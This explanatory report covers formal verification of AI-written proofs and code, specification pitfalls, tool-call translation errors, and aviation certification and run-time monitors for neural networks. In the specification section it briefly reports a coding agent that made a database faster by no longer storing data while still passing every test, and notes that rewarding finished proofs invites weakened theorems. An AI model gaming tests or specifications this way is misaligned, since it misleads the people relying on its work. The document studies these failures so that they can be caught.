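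OpenAI's Lean code proves that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field. Its definition of an algorithm allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper's theorem also allows division. Over infinite fields the difference doesn't matter, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions without changing the exponent. The paper also states that multiplying n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is about 2.8 million for n = 1,000. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) points out that the Lean code doesn't cover this formula. Go Check Yourself also rebuilt all 257,771 lines of Lean that the proof of the exponent depends on and ran them through two checkers, one written in C++ and the other in Rust. Both accepted the proof.

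### A proved exponent is not a fast program

An exponent leaves out constant factors. If a method took, for example, a million times n^2.25 operations, it would beat the schoolbook method's n³ only once n^0.75 exceeded a million, at n = 100 million. A matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries and would fill 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Maier therefore expects no change to practical computing. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete algorithm, but only timing a program on real hardware can establish whether it is useful.

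AlphaDev, which DeepMind presented in 2023, searched for short sequences of processor instructions that sort a few numbers. It found one that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, where the previous best took 18. A program that only compares and moves three numbers can be tested completely, because there are only 13 possible arrangements, counting ties. DeepMind reported that the new routines were up to 70% faster on lists of five items and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000, and a standard C++ library adopted them. The routines did not change how sorting time grows with the length of the list.

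### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Most software contains no new algorithm, and the usual question is whether existing code is safe to run. People used to need years to prove this even for small systems. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic and the company Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

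Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had for these libraries. A fuzz test runs a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. It contains most of a specification, since it fixes how to call the library and what counts as a failure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

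The proofs are about compiled programs for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. Using compiled code prevents compiler bugs from undermining the result, but it makes the proofs very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. No person could read that much, but only the proof checker has to process it. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks.

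| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Whether the output is right |
| Code | 239 test entry points | Other ways of calling the libraries |
| Input | Under 64 megabytes | Anything larger |
| Processor | A model of RISC-V | x86 and ARM chips, and faulty hardware |
| Execution | One thread, with a fixed memory budget | Several threads running at once |
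| Supporting code | Built into the program | Loaded from the user's system at run time |

The right-hand column describes most real use. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, at run time, whereas the proofs used a simpler C library called musl. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Where it had to fix a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version, not the copies already in use.

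*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about every run of an x86 program that includes glibc, a first step towards such proofs for ordinary computers. x86 with glibc is more common than RISC-V with musl, but much harder to verify. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl on RISC-V, while the glibc version in this program has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The proof assumes one particular processor and a Linux kernel on which requests for memory never fail. It also does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins.

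A proof that a program never crashes does not show that the program does what it should, which is what many users care about most. A sorting program could overwrite its list with zeros and never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies such faults, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so a no-crash proof would miss most of them.

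Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove stronger properties in two cases. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the other 850 or so were known edge cases that the proof could not have revealed.

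### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The main objection to AI-written proofs is that a checker establishes only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a theorem can be useless for judging a program. The formal model may differ from the code that runs, or the specification may differ from what people want.

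The benchmark FaithformBench provides an example of a bad specification. A language model received the deliberately wrong algebra step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51." The right value is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem. Every specially trained translator in the study silently made changes of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements made the most.

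A mistake that makes a statement harder to prove does less harm. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but lets all the numbers be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so the error comes to light. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, and rewarding a system for finished proofs encourages them.

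A more practical example is lean-zip, a compression program described in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026). It has a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. This property is essential, but a program that returns its input unchanged in both directions also has it, and compresses nothing. A full specification must also constrain the format or size of the output. Tests can be weak in the same way. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test.

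A formal model can also differ from the code it is meant to describe. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such formal models scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real system.

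Code that the proof doesn't cover can also fail. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) cites a test that ran Lean-proved code 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library's developers, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that returned wrong results because of a bug in an internal layer beneath the main code. It points out that users get the wrong output whichever layer is at fault.

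### How people check the statement

People can concentrate on checking the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. With a tool called Comparator, a person reads and approves a file containing only the definitions and the theorem. Comparator then checks that the finished proof establishes exactly that theorem and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Axiom, which used AI agents to verify cryptographic circuits, relies on Comparator to keep the agents from altering the theorem. According to Maier, the file for the 9/4 result is short and readable.

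Reading the statement can still be a lot of work. An AI system recently proved a huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, in Lean, and the essential definitions run to about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that getting definitions into a form people could audit was harder than producing the proofs.

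It also helps to check whether the published code proves the advertised result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper, so the main result still depends on the written argument.

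Other remedies are partly automatic:

- A prover can be required to give an example that meets the theorem's assumptions. This would have exposed the 3^x = 5 error at once. Go Check Yourself did something similar for a consequence of the 9/4 proof, a minimum size for circuits that detect repeated words in a list. Its audit constructs a working circuit of this kind for every word length, so the theorem is not about an empty set.
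- A program can derive the specification from existing code, as in Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, where the task is to translate code from Rocq to Lean and any valid translation must behave like the original. This rules out convenient rewording, but any mistake in the original becomes part of the specification.
- A language model can translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and then compare the two. *New open tool* presents a program that does this. It will miss some errors, since in a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models acting as judges overlooked a quarter of the faults in specifications.
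- Engineers can run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs, as with the Python interpreter. This is ordinary testing, with the limits of ordinary testing, but it catches many mismatches cheaply.

None of these can prove that a specification matches what people want, because what they want exists only in their heads or in ordinary language. The textbook proof of Bellman–Ford has the same limitation, but its specification is easier to trust because it fits in one sentence and thousands of people have read it.

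### When a language model calls a calculator

In a familiar but weaker version of this arrangement, a chatbot can do exact arithmetic by sending the calculation to a calculator or by writing and running a short program. This removes the mistakes in carrying and aligning digits that language models make on their own. But nobody has proved that the calculation answers the user's question, and the model translates the question into a calculation anew each time.

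Suppose a user writes that a price rose by 20% to 90 and asks for the original price. The calculator calculates correctly in every row of this table.

| Mistake | Calculation sent | Result | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 ÷ 1.2 | 75 | It was 75 |
| Wrong procedure | 90 × 0.8 | 72 | It was 72 |
| Wrong input | 99 ÷ 1.2 | 82.5 | It was 82.5 |
| Misread result | 90 ÷ 1.2 | 75 | It rose by 75 |

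The model may also guess instead of using the calculator. An exact tool can make a wrong answer more convincing, because 82.5 looks carefully calculated.

AI-written Lean statements give some idea of how common translation errors can be, because there too a model translates ordinary language into input for an exact tool. In one 2026 study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about 29% compiled with the wrong meaning. Everyday arithmetic is much easier to translate than graduate mathematics, so the error rate for calculator calls is probably far lower.

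Small error rates still add up over long tasks. If each tool call has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, a task with 196 dependent calls, like the checksum calculation mentioned earlier, finishes without a mistake 82% of the time. The model can also make mistakes when copying long numbers into a call. If it gets one digit in 100,000 wrong, about 2% of calls to add two 1,000-digit numbers would contain a wrong input. Engineers can avoid this by letting the model pass the name of a file that holds the numbers.

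A model can also use programs already proved correct as tools, so that it doesn't have to write new code for each question. A route planner built on a verified shortest-path program would return the shortest route between the towns it receives and could reject a town that isn't on the map, but it could not detect that the user meant a different town with the same name.

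## What would a safety-critical system require?

In civil aviation, the allowed failure rate depends on how much harm a failure could do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the current figures in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last column of the table shows how many hours of failure-free testing would support each rate with 95% confidence, calculated with the 3/n rule.

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
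|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

Because the limits are worded with "about", a calculated rate of hazardous or catastrophic failures can be up to three times the stated one and still comply. Even with that allowance, testing a system against the catastrophic limit would take a billion hours.

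Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's figure. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

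Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

This argument is weaker for a small network that runs much faster than real time. Suppose a network gives advice once per second. A limit of one failure in a billion hours then allows one failure in 3.6 trillion pieces of advice, and checking that the network meets this limit takes about 11 trillion tests. At a million tests per second, the tests would take 125 days. For an algorithmic task, the classical algorithm can supply the right answers to check against.

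However, the test inputs would have to come from a simulator that matches real flights extremely well. Suppose the simulator omits a situation that occurs once in ten million flight hours, and the network fails in a tenth of such cases. This alone causes one failure per 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit, and testing in that simulator would never reveal it.

Other industries have the same difficulty with somewhat less strict targets. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in settings such as chemical plants. At the strictest of its four levels, a system that operates continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours, and 99% confidence takes 460 million. Past use of the same software can count towards the total only if its future inputs will have the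 same distribution as its past ones, so years of service in one plant may be poor evidence for another.

### Redundant versions

The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so aircraft designers use redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs compute the same output and the system takes the majority answer. If each program is wrong once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in about three of every trillion runs (3 · (10⁻⁶)²). At one run per second, this is one system failure in about 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour.

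Experiments give little support for the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Trained networks can share errors too. For example, all of Price and colleagues' addition models failed on long carries.

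Shared errors can also stay hidden for a long time. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the pair actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive options: engineers can lower the target to a level they can test, or they can stop trying to show by experiment that a system meets it.

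### What conventional assurance asks for

In practice, if a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance instead of billions of test hours. Development assurance is a set of controls on how people specify, design and check the system. The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. Its strictest level, A, is for software whose faults could lead to a catastrophic failure. Level B covers hazardous failures and level C covers major ones.

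| Evidence | Ordinary program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what each function must do | Possible for tasks such as sorting, but not for recognising a runway in a photograph |
| Traceability | Links each part of the code to a requirement | Individual weights have no requirement behind them |
| Structural coverage | Shows that the tests exercised all the code | Easy to achieve, but nearly meaningless |
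| Formal methods | Prove that the code meets its requirements | Can prove some properties of some networks |

Structural coverage shows most clearly why the old evidence does not carry over. Suppose a program sounds a warning if an aircraft is below 500 feet and descending. At level A, tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough: low and descending, low and climbing, and high and descending. If the programmer had left out the altitude condition, the third test would expose the mistake.

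The code that runs a neural network is a loop of multiplications and additions, with one decision that replaces negative values with zero. A single typical input produces both positive and negative values, so it runs every line and both outcomes of the decision, which gives the tests full coverage. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and coverage would be the same if those weights were random.

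Traceability fails for a related reason. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies drafting a guideline for machine learning in aviation, explains that people cannot directly understand a trained model's design or trace its details to what the system needs to do. Controllers extracted from networks, like those of Papazov and colleagues, avoid much of this problem because engineers can review them as ordinary tables of rules.

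For other networks, regulators want evidence about the data and the training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026), asks how developers selected and labelled the data and whether the data represent the system's operating conditions. It also asks for robustness tests and for monitoring after the system enters service. Most of this evidence supports a measured accuracy or a probabilistic bound rather than a worst-case guarantee.

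EASA may not require approval for an AI tool itself if the organisation using it fully verifies its output by other means. A planning tool whose routes all pass a trusted certificate checker would seem to qualify.

### Aviation guidance in late 2026

None of the three main efforts in Europe and the United States has yet produced finished guidance for using machine learning where a failure could be catastrophic.

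EASA has moved furthest on regulation. It sorts AI systems into three levels of autonomy. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems make decisions or take actions under human oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In November 2025 EASA proposed general specifications for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

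A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. A June 2026 draft of EASA's technical guidance extends to level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The systems closest to use have modest roles. Ryan describes finalists in a contest at EASA's September conference, including software that analyses safety reports and software that helps pilots compare their options. The developer of the pilot software says the pilot still makes the decisions, which limits what the software can do by itself. But EASA warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, because people can trust a system's output too much or too little.

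The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that conventional methods depend on a designer being able to explain every aspect of the design, which is hard to extend to a system that learned its task. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and keeping existing safety rules where they are adequate. It also separates learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. On September 28, 2026, the FAA had no draft aircraft-certification policy of any kind open for comment, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

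SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the detailed engineering guideline, ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. They formed a joint committee in 2019, and the first SAE ballot on the draft received about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 they were aiming for publication in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the guideline as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026 and supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

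As of the August 2025 draft, the guideline's first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to level C. Engineers can't use it if their hazard analysis calls for level A or B, the levels for software whose failure would do the most harm. Testing is still practical at level C. By the 3/n rule, supporting the rate allowed for major failures takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies could complete in about four months.

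The working group's descriptions of trained models are not entirely consistent. EUROCAE's page attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, although a network with fixed weights and arithmetic is deterministic. The 2025 presentation treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, but it also describes machine learning safety in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. Engineers can demand exact correctness from a network that sorts, but for one that interprets camera images they have to choose an acceptable error rate and make sure the rest of the system can tolerate it.

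*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds a safety case at the highest assurance level for a network that lines an aircraft up with a runway. It replaces a fixed list of required activities with arguments for three properties. The stated behaviour must match what people need, the system must behave as stated under foreseeable conditions, and anything in the system beyond what that behaviour requires must do no unacceptable harm. The approach needs further work, according to the paper.

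### Run-time assurance

Engineers can sometimes use a network without proving anything about it if a trusted part of the system can overrule it in time. This is called run-time assurance, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses it as one of the strategies for reducing risk. Run-time assurance needs a monitor that checks whether the situation is still recoverable, and a verified backup controller.

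Consider a car whose speed is under a network's control, with a stationary obstacle ahead. The backup controller simply applies the brakes. The system repeats these steps ten times per second:

1. The network proposes how hard to accelerate or brake.
2. The monitor measures the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.
3. It calculates whether the car could still stop if the network did its worst until the next check and the backup then took over.
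4. If so, the network's proposal goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over at once.

Suppose the car is travelling at speed v, and the network can accelerate it by at most a. The backup can slow it by b, and τ is the longest possible time from one check until brakes applied at the next check take hold. The car could travel up to

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b)

before it stops. The first two terms are the distance it covers before the brakes take hold, and the last is the braking distance from its new, higher speed. The network may stay in control only if the obstacle is farther away than this.

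For example, let v be 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a be 2 and b be 5 metres per second squared. If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to engage, τ is 0.5 seconds. The car covers 10.25 metres in those 0.5 seconds and reaches 21 metres per second, then needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The limit is therefore about 54.4 metres.

A simpler monitor might switch to the backup when the obstacle is 40 metres away, which is the braking distance at the current speed. But the car could still be accelerating until the brakes took hold. It would then hit the obstacle at almost 11 metres per second (about 38 km/h), even if the backup worked perfectly, because the backup would have started too late.

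With the right limit, we can prove that the car never hits the obstacle, provided that it passes the first check. The proof requires no assumptions about the network. The monitor leaves the network in control only after confirming that braking at the next check would be early enough. At the next check, it either confirms this again or applies the brakes, which the previous check showed would stop the car in time. As in the Bellman–Ford proof, each step relies on the one before.

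The proof assumes that the obstacle stays still, the sensors are accurate and the brakes achieve the stated deceleration. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the limit rises to about 98 metres. Engineers can use the wet-road limit all the time, but the backup will often interrupt a network that was driving safely. Like the classical fallbacks described earlier, run-time assurance guarantees safety but does not guarantee that the network will be useful.

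It also moves the burden of proof to a smaller part of the system. Suppose the network creates a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours. To keep catastrophes below one in a billion hours, the monitor and backup may fail in at most one in a million of these situations. Showing this by testing would take three million situations without a failure, or three billion hours again at the rate the network produces them. But a monitor this simple has an exact specification, so engineers can prove it correct instead.

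The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters has this structure, although it overrules a human pilot instead of a network. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. This is good evidence that a monitor and backup can work at high speed, but a network might create kinds of dangerous situations that pilots rarely get into.

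Some tasks have no suitable backup or no way to monitor the network. A car can usually stop as a backup, but an aircraft in flight can't. If a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, the monitor needs another sensor, such as radar, to check that estimate. Without another source of information, the monitor has nothing to compare the network's output with.

### When to use a learned component

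He and colleagues want researchers who publish on neural algorithmic reasoning to answer the question "why not just run the algorithm?" with evidence. Their checklist covers whether the task needs end-to-end training, whether the inputs are noisy or incomplete, whether anyone requires a certificate, how likely the inputs are to change after training, and how much computation and delay the application can tolerate.

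They see little reason to replace an efficient algorithm even when errors would do no serious harm. A trained copy may be slower and harder to debug, and it costs money to train and maintain. If the task needs only a mapping from inputs to outputs, not a reusable multi-step procedure, an ordinary neural network is often the more direct choice.

The case for a learned procedure is stronger when nobody can state the problem exactly. The costs may be uncertain, or the connections in a graph may be guesses from data. Sometimes the goal is hard to write down, and people can only show examples of good results. He and colleagues mention chip design, where engineers pursue aims that are difficult to measure. A stable pattern in the inputs can also strengthen the case. A delivery company that serves the same sites every day doesn't need a method that performs equally well on every possible map.

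A missing specification is a good reason to train a network, but it makes safety-critical use difficult because it also rules out a full proof that the network is correct. The most practical response is often to divide the task, as in these examples.

| Task | Learned part | Classical part |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shortest route with known travel times | None | The whole task |
| Find a route from noisy traffic data | Estimates the travel times | Finds the shortest route for those estimates |
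| Line up with a runway using a camera | Locates the runway in the image | Compares the result with other instruments and limits the controls |
| Arrange components on a chip | Proposes a layout | Checks the spacing and wiring rules |

Dividing the task can also turn a limit on the network's errors into a limit on the whole system's errors. In the second row, suppose every estimated travel time is within 10% of the true one. The estimated time for the truly fastest route is then at most 1.1 times its true time. The algorithm picks the route with the lowest estimate, so the chosen route's estimate is no higher than that. Its true time is at most its estimate divided by 0.9, which gives

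1.1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.22

times the fastest possible time. If the fastest route takes 90 minutes, the chosen one takes at most 110.

This limit holds for maps of any size because the search is exact and errors on individual roads cannot add up to more than it allows. But it depends on the network's error staying within 10% on every road involved, and with real traffic the evidence for that can only be statistical. If the network underestimates the travel time on one closed road, the algorithm may send every driver there.
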